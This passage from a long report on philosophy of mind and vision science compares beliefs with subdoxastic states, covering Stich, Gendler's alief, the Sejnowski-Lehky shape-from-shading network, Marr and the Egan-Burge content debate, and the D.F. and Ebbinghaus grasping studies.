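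Skidelsky sets out an objection by the philosopher Mark Richard that these states may influence more than they seem to, because one can join the steps of a causal chain. The disparity state leads to the belief that a square looks nearer, and that belief can combine with others to produce almost anything. Counted this way, the disparity state is as well connected as a belief. But the later steps depend only on how near the square looks. They would be the same if shading or overlap had produced the impression, so they make no use of d itself.

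### Do the two states share a content?

The comparison assumes that the speaker's stored rule and the linguist's belief have the same content. Stich's own account of content makes this a matter of degree. On his view, describing a state as representing p means that it resembles the belief that p in some interesting way, which may include its usual causes, some of the inferences it enters into or its other effects. How much resemblance is enough depends on the purposes of the inquiry. A scientist tracing how the brain computes depth has good reason to describe the disparity state as representing d. Someone who wants to know what the viewer will say or bet has little reason to, because the state doesn't affect speech or betting as the belief that d would.

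Richard suggests another reason to doubt that the content is shared. Someone may believe that if Twain is asleep there will be trouble, and also that Clemens is asleep, without expecting trouble, although Twain and Clemens are the same man. Both are plainly beliefs, but they fail to combine because they represent the man in different ways. A stored rule of grammar may fail to combine with beliefs for the same reason. The inference device in the previous section, which looked for matching strings, would also fail if one string were in a different code. So the speaker may need a new connection between her grammar and her reasoning, or she may already have one but need a translation because it carries a code her reasoning can't use.

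Gareth Evans and Martin Davies, whom Skidelsky also discusses, make a more ambitious proposal. Evans held that thoughts obey a *generality constraint*. If a person can think that a is F, she can also think that a is G, for any property G of which she has a conception. Someone with concepts of 20 things and 30 properties can thus combine these 50 abilities to form 600 simple thoughts. Davies says that states that obey this constraint have *conceptual content*, and that subdoxastic states have *non-conceptual content*, which a person can have without possessing the concepts needed to state it. For example, a viewer may think that a poster is red while her visual system represents a dot as displaced by five seconds of arc. She may be unable to think that the poster is displaced by that amount, because she has no concept of disparity, and the system that measures disparity may have no way to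 represent posters.

If Davies is right, the difference lies in content after all, and a full description of the speaker's state would include the fact that its content is non-conceptual. An observer could then predict that the state won't combine with beliefs. But it is hard to see how the observer could find out that the content was non-conceptual except by checking what the state combines with. A linguist might have every concept needed to state r but never have worked out that r is a rule of her language. She would store r and still not draw the conclusion about Chomsky. Davies can reply that her stored state is not built from her concepts, but this seems to be true because the state is not connected to her other thoughts, which is a fact about architecture. Skidelsky doubts that concepts, access or integration can provide a principled boundary, although she accepts that there is an intuitive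 one.

### When access and integration come apart

Stich suspected that access and integration go together for a reason, but he didn't know what it was. Declan Smithies, writing in the Brains Blog's *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argues that access alone makes a state a belief. He wants to explain why people can be irrational in their beliefs but not in their subdoxastic states, and he changes the Chomsky example in two ways:

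1. The speaker is disposed to judge that r when she considers it, and she believes the conditional, but she is not disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Smithies finds this irrational, so he counts her state as a belief even though it is isolated.
2. The speaker is disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but she is not disposed to judge that r. This also seems irrational to him, because nothing she would accept supports the conclusion. He counts this state as subdoxastic even though it is integrated.

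Malmgren, in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, objects that these descriptions do not explain why the inference fails. Smithies also appeals to Capgras delusion, in which patients believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them but often do not draw the expected conclusions. Malmgren replies that brain damage or some other impairment probably blocks inferences that the belief would otherwise enter. Such a belief differs from a state that is isolated because of its normal place in the mind. She finds it implausible that rationality requires people to perform operations they could not perform without substantially reorganising their minds.

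Her distinction also matters for prediction. If something is blocking a belief, removing the obstacle should let the belief combine with others again, but for a stored rule of grammar there is no obstacle to remove.

Ordinary beliefs also sometimes fail to combine. Marley-Payne points out in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* that people may fail to think of a four-letter English word ending in "-eny", even though they can spell "deny" when asked. A single missed inference is therefore weak evidence that a state isn't a belief. The grammar case is stronger because ordinary prompts don't help. People see the answer at once when someone says "deny", but most speakers can hear any number of sentences that follow r without arriving at r.

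Marley-Payne also describes a rally from the 2006 Wimbledon final. Roger Federer hit three backhands down one side to hold Rafael Nadal there, sent two hard shots to the other side and then won the point with a sharp angle. His plan drew on what he knew about Nadal's speed, his own abilities and how the ball moves, yet he had no time to deliberate. The rally is good evidence that people can integrate information without conscious reasoning, but weaker evidence that they can do so without access to that information, since Federer might have been able to explain the plan afterwards.

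An observer can use both marks to predict behaviour. Access predicts what a person will say if someone asks her whether r is true, and integration predicts what she will conclude from r. In Smithies's imaginary cases these predictions diverge, so the observer would need to know about both marks.

### Harman: inference all the way down

As Stich reads *Thought* (1973), Gilbert Harman rejected the boundary between beliefs and subdoxastic states. Harman noted that people judge distance from cues such as overlapping surfaces and texture gradients, and that it is natural to call this inference, just as we say that computers infer. The premises can't be beliefs about how things look, because inference has already helped determine how things look, so he traced them back to the stimulation of the retina. Since a perceiver uses these stimulations "in the way one uses beliefs in inference", Harman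 saw some reason to say that the perceiver believes them.

Stich agrees that perception may involve inference at every level. He treats this as an empirical question about how similar the processes are, which can't be settled by whether the word "inference" sounds natural. But he rejects the assumption that only beliefs can take part in inference. The disagreement is substantive, because anyone who adopted Harman's usage would still need a term for the beliefs that people can report and combine freely.

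Harman also had trouble saying what the perceiver believes. Most people know nothing about their retinas, so they don't seem to have beliefs about them. He answered that the stimulations are themselves the data, and that their content may be impossible to put into words. Stich replies that every candidate sentence would fail because the perceiver couldn't report the supposed belief or reason from it, whatever its content. Once we stop calling the state a belief, we can give it an ordinary content.

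Ludwig and Munroe argue in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement* that both men concede too much. On a widely held view, inferring means taking one's premises to support a conclusion and drawing the conclusion for that reason. A part of the visual system does not do this, unless one imagines a small person inside it. They conclude that these processes are not inferences, though describing them as inferences can help scientists predict illusions.

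### Why the lines still look unequal

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in arrowheads that point inwards. The second line looks longer, even after people measure both and are convinced that they are equal.

Jerry Fodor used this illusion in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) to support his view that perception depends on *modules*, specialised systems that work fast and largely on their own. A module is *informationally encapsulated*, meaning it can't draw on most of what the person believes. Fodor thought this was useful because an animal that saw only what it expected to see would miss dangers. He thought that ordinary reasoning, by contrast, can bring any belief to bear on any other, much as Stich describes.

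A similar illusion shows how this might work step by step. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal bars lie across a drawing of a railway track that recedes into the distance, and the upper bar looks longer. Ludwig and Munroe present the standard explanation, which uses Emmert's law:

perceived size = k × perceived distance × visual angle,

where k is a constant. The bars take up the same visual angle. If the converging rails made the upper bar seem 1.5 times as far away, the law would make it look 1.5 times as long. The viewer knows that the page is flat and that both bars are about equally far from her eyes. If the visual system used that belief, the ratio would be 1 and the illusion would disappear. It persists, so the system must be taking distance from the drawing and not from her beliefs.

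The viewer's belief that the lines are equal predicts what she will say about them and how much string she would cut to match each one, but not how they look to her. Nor does their look settle how she will reach for them, since the brain has partly separate visual routes for guiding action. Her specialised visual system can't use information that her reasoning has, which is the reverse of Stich's case, where the speaker's reasoning can't use information held in a specialised system.

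How sharply this separates perception from belief depends on how thought itself is organised. Peter Carruthers has argued that the mind is modular throughout. Marley-Payne notes that, if so, even the beliefs people can state would be isolated from one another, and nothing would count as a belief under a definition that requires every belief to be able to combine with every other.

### Fear on a glass walkway

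The same kind of conflict can affect what people do. Visitors to the Grand Canyon can walk out over it on a glass bridge. A typical visitor knows the glass is strong and sincerely says she is in no danger, but she trembles, sweats and wants to get off.

In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2008) explains such cases with a new kind of mental state she calls an *alief*. An alief links a representation, a feeling and a tendency to act, and something in the person or her surroundings sets it off. The visitor believes that the bridge is safe, but the view through the glass triggers an alief about height and danger, along with fear and an urge to leave. An alief produces a response directly, without the desire that a belief needs to produce action. Gendler also holds that beliefs change at once when the evidence changes, as the visitor's belief would if she learned of a crack in the glass.

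Marley-Payne replies that this contrast is too sharp. People's stated beliefs often respond slowly or selectively to evidence. A student may need to read a proof several times before accepting that some infinities are larger than others. A meat-eater may dismiss everything he hears about slaughterhouses but change his mind when he visits one. The visitor's trembling also responds to evidence of a kind, since it starts when she sees the drop. If she jumped up and down on the glass and saw that it held, the trembling might stop. Marley-Payne concludes that we should also count the state behind the trembling as a belief if it is sophisticated enough.

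Another example supports his case better. Ben learns that roadworks have closed the bridge on his way to work, and he tells people he will take a different route, but in the morning he sets off along the old one. He takes his dry cleaning with him because the old route passes the cleaner's. The state guiding his driving combines with his other aims, so it looks more like a belief than a triggered response. The description of the trembling visitor does not show that her fear combines with other aims in this way.

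A third explanation is that beliefs are *fragmented*, meaning that a person stores them in separate groups, which different situations call up. *The Limits of the Doxastic* (Crane and Farkas, 2022) lists this among the alternatives to alief.

All three explanations can account for the trembling by adding a second state about danger. But that state's content alone doesn't explain why the visitor trembles while still saying she is safe. We also have to suppose that the state affects her body more than her answers. Jumping on the glass would be a useful but not decisive test. If the trembling stopped at once, Marley-Payne could say that she had revised a belief, and Gendler could say that the feel of solid glass had set off a different alief.

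## Edge detectors in early vision

In the late 1950s, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats while showing the animals patterns of light. Spots of light, which strongly activate cells in the eye, had little effect on these cortical cells. Most responded best to a bar of light, or a border between light and dark, at a particular angle in a particular part of the animal's field of view. When they turned the bar well away from that angle, the cell usually stopped responding.

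The pattern of inputs that drives a cell is its *receptive field*. Hubel and Wiesel called a cell *simple* if its receptive field had separate regions where light excited or inhibited it. *Complex* cells had no such regions and responded to a bar at the right angle anywhere in the field. Both kinds became known as edge detectors. According to *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (Sejnowski and Lehky, 1987), researchers generally assumed that the cells' function was to find the boundaries of objects. On this reading, an active cell has the content "there is an edge here, at this angle". Someone who relied on the label would expect the cell to help find outlines and to matter little where a picture has none.

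There were reasons to doubt that cells in the visual cortex are simply edge detectors. Most of them prefer bars and edges, yet boundaries take up little of a typical image, and the cells also respond, less vigorously, to texture and gradual changes in brightness. Sejnowski (1987), in *Computation in Cerebral Cortex*, notes that a cortical cell rarely responds to one property alone, and that its response usually falls off gently away from its preferred value. A moderate response could therefore come from a faint edge at the preferred angle or a strong one at a slightly different angle. Hubel and Wiesel (1979), in *Brain Mechanisms of Vision*, themselves remarked that neurobiologists' intuitions about what the brain does "have so often been wrong".

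The edge label rested almost entirely on what drove the cells. A similar label for cells in the frog's eye had better support, because it also drew on the animal's behaviour. Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, quotes the physiologist Horace Barlow, who found that certain cells in the frog's retina respond most to something like a small black disc moving to and fro. Barlow called them "bug detectors" partly because a frog shown such a disc turns towards it, jumps and snaps.

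### A network trained on pictures without edges

Sejnowski and Lehky built a network to recover the shape of a surface from its shading. At any point, a surface can curve by different amounts in different directions. A drinks can, for example, is curved around its middle but straight from top to bottom. The largest and smallest curvatures at a point are called the *principal curvatures*, and their directions are always at right angles to each other. They are hard to recover from a picture because brightness also depends on where the light comes from and on the angle of the surface to the viewer.

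The training set consisted of 2,000 computer-generated images of smooth, matt, curved surfaces. The images differed in the direction of the light, the size and direction of the curvatures, and the position of the surface. None contained a sharp boundary, so the network had only shading to learn from.

The network's 122 input units covered 61 points of the image, with two units at each point. One responded when the centre of a small patch was brighter than its surroundings, and the other when it was darker. Many cells in the eye have this *centre-surround* arrangement. The 24 output units formed a grid. Each of the six columns responded most strongly to a different direction of curvature. Two of the four rows were for the larger curvature and two for the smaller, with one row in each pair for convex surfaces and one for concave. No output unit could identify a surface by itself, because many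 combinations of curvature and direction produced the same activity in it. The pattern of activity across all the units was needed, much as the eye distinguishes many colours by comparing the responses of only three types of receptor.

The network had 27 hidden units between its inputs and outputs. Their connections began with small random strengths, and after each image a learning procedure adjusted them slightly to bring the outputs closer to the correct values. After about 40,000 trials, or 20 passes through the images, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values. The network also did well on images outside the training set. About 20 hidden units would have been enough, since the rest never developed a useful role and removing them did not change the performance.

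The training did not specify what the hidden units should respond to, but most of them developed oriented receptive fields like those of simple cells. Like some complex cells, the output units responded to a bar at the right angle anywhere in their field, and responded less when the bar was too long. An experimenter who probed the network with bars, as Hubel and Wiesel had probed the cat, could easily have concluded that it was built to find edges.

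What the hidden units contributed became clear only from their connections to the output units.

| Receptive field of the hidden unit | Where its outgoing connections differed most | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Oriented | Between columns | Direction of the greatest curvature |
| Oriented | Between the rows for convex and concave surfaces | Whether the surface was convex or concave |
| Circular (a few units) | Between the rows for larger and smaller curvature | Ratio of the two curvatures |

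The table simplifies a little, since some receptive fields were irregular and some units may have worked only in combination. But it shows that mapping receptive fields was not enough to show what a unit did, because a unit that contributed the direction of curvature and one that distinguished bumps from hollows could both look like edge detectors. Sejnowski and Lehky therefore introduced the term *projective field* for the pattern of connections from a unit to the units it influences. A label can describe either field, and researchers who label features in language models must likewise choose whether to describe a feature's inputs or its outputs.

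Everything the network computed about pictures without edges passed through these units, although the edge label suggests they should have little to do in such cases. They were needed because their outputs went to units that learned to represent curvature, not to anything that traced outlines. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) concluded more generally, in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, that it is difficult to deduce a neuron's function from its receptive field alone.

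### What the model leaves open about the brain

The model shows that cells with oriented receptive fields could help to recover curvature, but not that the cells in the cat's cortex do so. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a network on a different task, reproducing patches of natural photographs while keeping as few units active as possible, and its units also developed oriented receptive fields. If several tasks lead to the same receptive fields, finding those fields in the brain is weak evidence that it performs any particular one of those tasks.

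The network was also much simpler than the cortex. It received an image of a single patch of surface, which Sejnowski and Lehky compare to viewing the world through a long, narrow tube, and it was not connected to networks for neighbouring patches. In every training image, the light came from above and the two curvatures had the same sign. People judge shape from outlines and other cues as well as shading, and their estimates from shading alone are approximate.

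Sejnowski and Lehky suggested testing real cells with shaded surfaces, and later experiments have done something similar. In 2002, Tai Sing Lee and colleagues reported that cells in V1 and V2, the first two visual areas of monkeys' brains, responded more strongly to a shape whose shading made it stand out from the shapes around it. The extra response came late and was clearest after the monkeys had used the shapes in a task. This timing and the effect of the task suggest that the response depended partly on feedback or on signals from neighbouring cells, neither of which the 1987 network had. In 2021, Ramanujan Srinath and colleagues found many cells in a later area, V4, that respond to solid shape.

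Hong Zhou, Howard Friedman and Rüdiger von der Heydt found in 2000 that more than half of the edge-selective cells they recorded in V2 responded differently to the same border depending on which side the object was on. Far fewer cells in V1 did. The label "object boundary" fits a cell whose response depends on the object's side better than one that responds to any border between light and dark.

Together, these results make it likely that the oriented cells in V1 supply later areas with information about both boundaries and surfaces. They do not identify a group of V1 cells that does the same job as the network's hidden units. Researchers still use the idea that a small patch of shading carries useful information about curvature. For example, *Curvature Fields from Shading Fields* (2023) describes a model that computes a measure of curvature separately within each receptive field.

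### Marr's three levels

David Marr had shared the early excitement about single cells, but by the early 1970s he thought something was missing. Suppose someone found a cell that fired only when a person saw their grandmother. Marr pointed out that we would then know that the cell exists, but not why the brain has it or how to build it from other cells. He thought that a researcher who understood such a cell should be able to program a computer to do the same thing.

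Attempts to program computers to find edges showed that the task was much harder than the label "edge detector" suggests. Textured surfaces produce many false edges, and real edges fade in and out along their length. Some of the most important edges in a scene produce no change in brightness. A sharp change in brightness may not mark the boundary of an object. Zucker observes in *Stereo, Shading, and Surfaces* that a smooth change may come either from shading or from the material itself.

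Marr concluded that researchers need to understand a system like vision at three levels. He illustrates them with a cash register:

1. The *computational theory* says what the machine does and why. A cash register adds, because addition fits our ideas about how prices should combine. For example, the order in which a customer presents the goods should not affect the bill.
2. The level of *representation and algorithm* says how it does this, such as by writing numbers in base ten, adding the last digits first and carrying.
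3. The *hardware implementation* is the physical machinery. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as a machine with transistors.

These levels are only loosely connected, so knowing one leaves many possibilities open at the others. Marr therefore advised extreme caution in inferring algorithms and representations from recordings of cells. In this report, "architecture" covers parts of his lower two levels.

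### The edge-finding operator

The first step in Marr's theory of vision applies the same calculation at every point of the image. Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, reproduces his formula for it. Each point in a small patch gets a weight that depends on its distance r from the centre of the patch:

∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴) × (1 − r²/2σ²) × e^(−r²/2σ²)

Here G is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve that blurs the image slightly to reduce noise, ∇² (the Laplacian) measures how the rate of change in brightness is itself changing, and σ sets the size of the patch. The calculation multiplies the brightness at each point by its weight and adds up the results. The weights are negative within √2 × σ of the centre and positive farther out, the same centre-surround pattern found in many cells in the eye.

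A one-dimensional version without the blurring is easy to work out by hand. For each point in a row, it adds the brightness of the two neighbours and subtracts twice the point's own brightness.

| Row of the image | Brightness | Result for the five middle points |
|---|---|---|
| Border between dark and light | 2, 2, 2, 6, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 4, 0, −4, 0 |
| Even change in brightness | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
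| Shading on a curved surface | 0, 5, 8, 9, 8, 5, 0 | −2, −2, −2, −2, −2 |

At the border, the result changes from positive to negative. In Marr's theory, the visual system detects these *zero-crossings* because they occur where brightness changes sharply. A single zero-crossing is poor evidence of anything in the scene, but when zero-crossings appear in the same place for patches of several sizes, they probably mark a real change, such as the edge of an object or a change of material.

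The curved surface has no zero-crossing, so a later stage that looked only for sign changes would find nothing. A stage that used the size of the result could use the steady −2, which shows that brightness is levelling off and then falling. In Sejnowski and Lehky's network, the input units applied the Laplacian of a Gaussian, the same operator as in Marr's theory, and later units used the size of the results to recover curvature. The same first step can therefore lead to outlines or to curved surfaces, depending on how later stages use its output.

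### Burge: the environment fixes what the states represent

In 1986, the philosopher Tyler Burge used Marr's theory to argue against *individualism*, the view that the nature of a creature's mental states does not depend on its surroundings. In his example, thin shadows normally cause a certain internal state in a perceiver. In another world where light behaves differently, thin cracks normally cause the same physical state in a physically identical perceiver. According to Burge, the first perceiver's state represents a shadow and the second's represents a crack.

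Burge thinks this difference matters to science, because a theory of vision is supposed to explain how perceivers get things right, and what counts as right depends on what is there. He also points to the assumptions about the world on which Marr's theory relies, one of which is that most objects are rigid. Shimon Ullman proved that if an object is rigid, three different views of four points on it (not all in one plane) are enough to recover its three-dimensional structure. The method works because most things around us are rigid. In an interview with Carlos Muñoz-Suárez, Burge says that perceptual psychology had long taken a framework like his for granted without spelling it out.

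### Egan: the mathematics explains, and "edge" is a gloss

Egan agrees that scientists usually describe visual states as representing things in the environment, but she denies that these descriptions are part of the theory that explains how the system works. An assumption such as rigidity is built into a visual mechanism only in the sense that the mechanism succeeds if the assumption is true. The same mechanism could exist in a world where nothing was rigid, although an animal that relied on it there might not survive.

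Egan borrows an example from Martin Davies in which a component of one creature's visual system, the "visex", works out the shape of surfaces from binocular disparity, while a physically identical component of another creature's auditory system, the "audex", works out properties of sounds. If a surgeon swapped the two, neither creature would behave any differently. She concludes that they are the same computational mechanism, although one represents surfaces and the other represents sounds.

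In her later work, Egan distinguishes two kinds of content. The *mathematical content* of Marr's filter is that its inputs stand for numbers and its outputs for the result of applying ∇²G to them, and this is the same in any environment. Its *cognitive content*, such as "edge", belongs to an informal gloss that shows how the calculation helps an animal to see. Egan imagines a device called Visua whose states track edges on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an exact copy track shadows. A textbook for readers on both planets could describe the device as representing "edgedows", a category that includes both. The new word would make the book harder to read but wouldn't change its account of the mechanism.

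The 1987 network offers a more realistic test. The light always came from above during training, so the network learned to treat a patch that was brighter towards the top as a bump. A bump lit from below looks like a hollow lit from above, so the network would probably classify it as a hollow. The mathematical description predicts this error because the network carries out the same calculation on a new image. Someone using the label "this unit distinguishes bumps from hollows" could predict the error only if they also knew about the light. Egan seems right that the mathematical description is the better guide when the environment changes. In the usual environment, the ordinary label gives the same answers and is much easier to use.

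### Can the mathematics do without content?

One objection is that the filter may compute something different when its surroundings change. Heemskerk notes that cortical cells can adjust to their inputs, so a piece of visual cortex might come to compute something else if a surgeon moved it to another system. Experiments on ferrets support this. In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported on ferrets whose eye signals had been rerouted at birth to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells there developed receptive fields like those in visual cortex, and when signals from a light arrived only by this route, the ferrets responded to it as a light, not a sound.

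This doesn't refute Egan's example, because she stipulates that the two components are physically identical when they are swapped. But it suggests that such pairs would be rare in a brain that learns. The brain may more often apply the same type of calculation to different things. In *Computational models of cortical visual processing*, Heeger, Simoncelli and Movshon model simple cells and also cells in a later area that respond to moving patterns, and the two models have the same basic structure.

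In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Michael Kirchhoff raises a different worry, that Egan confuses the model with the thing it models. His main example is Marr's operator. An exact formula for what cells do is an idealisation. Egan replies that the model is true of the brain if the brain has the properties the model describes. For prediction, the brain may only need to have those properties approximately.

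Oron Shagrir argues in *Content, Computation and Externalism* that content helps to determine which computation a system performs, though he acknowledges that most philosophers disagree. A simple electronic device illustrates the problem with leaving content out. It has two inputs and one output, each of which can be at a low, medium or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low and medium in every other case.

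| Voltages that count as 1 | When the output is 1 | Function |
|---|---|---|
| High only | When both inputs are 1 | AND |
| Medium and high | When at least one input is 1 | OR |

The device computes both functions at once, and nothing inside it makes either one the correct description. Shagrir would choose between them by what the states represent, but one could also choose by how the next component responds. If that component responds only to high voltages, the device serves as an AND gate. If it also responds to medium voltages, the device serves as an OR gate. So the choice of mathematical description may depend on the component that receives the output.

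Heemskerk responds to Egan more directly, and accepts her two conditions for content to be part of a scientific explanation. A change in content must change what the system does or how it does it, and the content must be fixed by a natural relation rather than by the scientist's convenience. He argues that work on face recognition by Le Chang and Doris Tsao (2017) meets both conditions, because what the cells represent depends on the differences they can encode and on what the system can decode from them. If he is right, the content is real and explains behaviour. But a later stage does the decoding, so his defence of content also relies on the stage that reads the cells.

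### Content that depends on use

Egan writes that "use is crucial" to cognitive content. A state's regular connection with edges would not justify calling it a representation of edges unless the system used the state in a way that helped it see. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea go further, holding that use helps give a state its content regardless of how anyone finds it convenient to describe that state.

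Millikan's theory starts from the *consumer* of a signal, which is whatever responds to it, whether part of the same system or another animal. The signal's content is the condition that must hold for this response to do its job in the normal way. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving has helped beavers survive only when there was danger, so the slap means danger, even if many slaps are false alarms. Shea's theory starts from the outcomes that evolution or learning has led a system to produce reliably. On his account, a state's content is the condition whose connection with that state explains how the system achieves those outcomes.

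On this view, the hidden units represent surface curvature rather than edges. An oriented unit's activity depends on both borders between light and dark and the direction in which a surface curves. But training favoured connections that gave the right curvature, and only the link with curvature explains how the network succeeded. "Edge" was therefore the wrong content for these units, so this is not a case of architecture overriding the correct content. The view also implies that content and architecture can't be fully separated, because a unit with different outgoing connections might have a different content even if its receptive field stayed the same.

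The "danger" label on the robot that heads for danger may have been wrong for the same reason. A supporter of prediction from content could therefore say that both predictions failed only because the labels were wrong.

### Does use rescue prediction?

This defence works only for someone who can find out how the system uses the state. In the 1987 network, looking at the outgoing connections was enough. In an animal, researchers might stimulate or silence a cell and observe the effect. Sometimes a system's history is enough for a rough idea. Anyone who knew that the network had been trained to recover curvature could have guessed, without looking at its connections, that its hidden units had something to do with curvature, but not which units contributed direction and which distinguished bumps from hollows.

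If a researcher labels a unit "convex or concave" because of its effect on the outputs, it is circular to say that the label predicts that effect. But she can use the label to make new predictions. If she silenced all the units with this label and showed the network new images, the network should confuse bumps with hollows more often while still getting the direction of curvature roughly right. If its errors were mainly about direction, the label would be wrong. The label is also far shorter than a list of the unit's 146 connections, so it remains useful after the wiring is known.

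The frog shows that the content assigned by a theory of use is not always the best one for predicting behaviour. On Millikan's theory, the frog's "bug detector" represents food, because snapping has helped frogs only when it got them something to eat. Yet frogs also snap at pellets, and in 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move. Karen Neander, who ties content more closely to what a sensory system has the function of responding to, would say that the state represents something small, dark and moving. That content predicts much better when the frog will snap, while "food" better explains why frogs have such cells. Egan thinks that the choice between these contents depends on what the theorist wants to explain, and for prediction she seems to be right.

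To predict the snap, an observer needs to know that small, dark, moving things activate the cells (a fact about the receptive field) and that this activity leads to snapping (a fact about what happens downstream). A theory of use can combine these facts in one description of content, but the observer still has to discover both.

A state is harder to describe in this way when several parts of the system use it. Suppose someone added a second set of output units to the 1987 network and trained them to trace outlines in drawings, leaving the hidden units unchanged. An oriented hidden unit might then help with both tasks. Its activity would carry information about how a surface curves for the original outputs and about where a line runs for the new ones. A theory of use could give the unit two contents, one for each set of outputs, but an observer couldn't use either to predict what the whole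 system did without also knowing which outputs controlled its behaviour. V1 may well be in this position, since it sends signals to several later areas that use them for different purposes.

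## Two routes in the human brain: grasping and face recognition

Beyond V1, the visual areas of a primate's brain form two broad streams. The *ventral stream* runs to the lower part of the temporal lobe, and the *dorsal stream* runs to the back of the parietal lobe, near the top of the head. In 1982, Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin proposed that the ventral stream identifies objects and the dorsal stream locates them. Milner and Goodale (1998) argue in *The Visual Brain in Action* that both streams process size, shape and orientation, but that the ventral stream supports recognition, memory and planning, while the dorsal stream guides movements such as reaching and grasping.

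Ungerleider and Mishkin separate the streams by content, while Milner and Goodale separate them mainly by what uses their output. If Milner and Goodale are right, the label "this block is five centimetres wide" could describe two different states in the same brain. Someone predicting behaviour from the label would need to know which state it described.

### A patient who could post a card

In 1988, a 34-year-old woman known as D.F. nearly died of carbon monoxide poisoning from a badly vented water heater. According to *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014), she could still see colours and textures afterwards, but she could no longer recognise objects, or even her husband, by sight. She couldn't tell a square block of wood from an oblong one with the same surface area.

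Milner, Goodale and their colleagues tested her with a slot that they could turn to any angle. In one task she held a card and tried to turn it to match the slot. According to *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, she kept her arm still, and the angles she chose had little or no relation to the slot's. In the other task she reached out and posted the card through the slot without difficulty. Her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it left the starting position, so she wasn't finding the angle by bumping the card against the edges.

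*A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them* (Goodale, Milner and colleagues, 1991) reported a similar contrast for size. When D.F. tried to show the width of a block by opening her finger and thumb, the opening was unrelated to the true width. When she reached for the same blocks, she opened her hand wider for wider blocks, well before touching them. Patients with *optic ataxia*, which usually follows damage to the dorsal stream, show roughly the reverse. They can report where an object is and how it is turned, but they reach to the wrong place or hold their hand at the wrong angle.

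D.F. is an imperfect example of one stream working without the other, because she also has damage in the dorsal stream and misreaches for targets at the edge of her view. In 2012, Marc Himmelbach and colleagues compared her earlier results with those of 20 new control participants and found that she was slightly worse at posting the card. Whitwell and colleagues combined several studies of her grasping and found that her grip widened less with block width than other people's did. But her estimates of width didn't increase with the true width at all, and the gap between her grasping and her estimates was far outside the range of the controls.

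Thomas Schenk suggested that D.F. might feel how wide each block is when she grasps it and use this to correct her later grasps. When he used a mirror to make a block appear where there was nothing to hold, her grip stopped varying with the block's apparent width. Whitwell and colleagues repeated the test with a real block behind the mirror. This block was always the same width, so touching it gave her no information about the one she saw, yet her grip again varied with the visible width. They also let her pick up each block straight after estimating its width, and her estimates still didn't improve. These results are strong evidence against Schenk's explanation. They suggest that she needs to touch something for the movement to remain a real grasp rather than a mimed one.

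D.F.'s grip shows that some state in her brain carries the width of the block, yet she cannot tell a wide block from a narrow one or remember the width for a few seconds. An observer who knew only that the state existed would expect her to do both. When she closed her eyes for two seconds before reaching, her grip no longer varied with width, although healthy people's grip still did after 30 seconds. A general memory problem does not explain this, since she opened her hand wider to mime picking up an orange than a strawberry. She also failed when she had to make the same movement beside the object instead of towards it. To predict these results, the observer would also need to know that the width signal reaches the system that controls immediate movements towards the object, but not those for speech, memory or movements made elsewhere.

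### Does an illusion change the grip?

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc looks larger when small circles surround it and smaller when large circles do. As with the Müller-Lyer lines, knowing the true size doesn't remove the effect. If healthy people also have separate streams for perception and action, the illusion might change how large the disc looks without changing how they grasp it.

Aglioti, Desouza and Goodale (1995), in *Size-contrast illusions deceive the eye but not the hand*, tested this with thin solid discs and two sets of circles side by side. Participants picked up one disc if the two looked equal and the other if they looked different, so their choice showed what they saw. As they reached, the experimenters measured the widest opening between finger and thumb. The experimenters reported that the disc's true size largely determined this opening, and many people took the result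 to mean that action is immune to illusions.

The illusion did have some effect on grip. *The functional subdivision of the visual brain* (Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues, 2016) lists six earlier studies, with 146 participants in all, that found effects of 0.95 to 1.6 millimetres, the largest in the 1995 experiment. The dispute was therefore about whether the illusion affected grip less than it affected judgement, and the answer depends on how the two effects are compared.

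Critics found two problems with the comparisons. One is that people judged two discs against each other but reached for only one at a time. When people compare two discs directly, the illusion is about 50 per cent larger than the sum of the effects measured by comparing each disc with a neutral one. If the separate effects add up to 1.6 millimetres, a direct comparison would give about 2.4 millimetres. A grip effect of 1.6 millimetres would then make it look as if grip partly resisted the illusion, even if grip and perception used exactly the same information.

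The other problem is that participants exaggerate differences when they show the size of a disc with finger and thumb. They typically open their fingers about 1.6 millimetres wider for each extra millimetre of disc size. The same internal state can therefore produce outputs of different sizes, as with the robots in the first section. To compare tasks, researchers divide each effect by the slope of the response, which is how much the response changes for each millimetre of real change in size.

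### The replication in four laboratories

Kopiske and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and methods, and a journal accepted the plan, before they collected any data. They tested 144 people, 36 in each of four laboratories, showing them one display at a time. The discs were 28, 30 or 32 millimetres across. Participants grasped them, chose a matching circle from a printed series, and showed the size with finger and thumb, with and without a view of the hand.

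The average grip was 69.12 millimetres with the usual small circles and 67.97 with the usual large ones, a difference of 1.15 millimetres. This is about 0.47 standard deviations of the individual differences, compared with an average of 0.73 in the earlier studies. Dividing 1.15 by the slope for grasping, 0.92, gives an illusory change in size of 1.25 millimetres. The table shows how this single change would affect each response.

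| Task | Slope | Expected effect of a 1.25 mm illusory change |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping the disc | 0.92 | 1.15 mm |
| Choosing a matching circle | 1.19 | 1.49 mm |
| Showing the size, hand visible | 1.41 | 1.76 mm |
| Showing the size, hand hidden | 1.60 | 2.00 mm |

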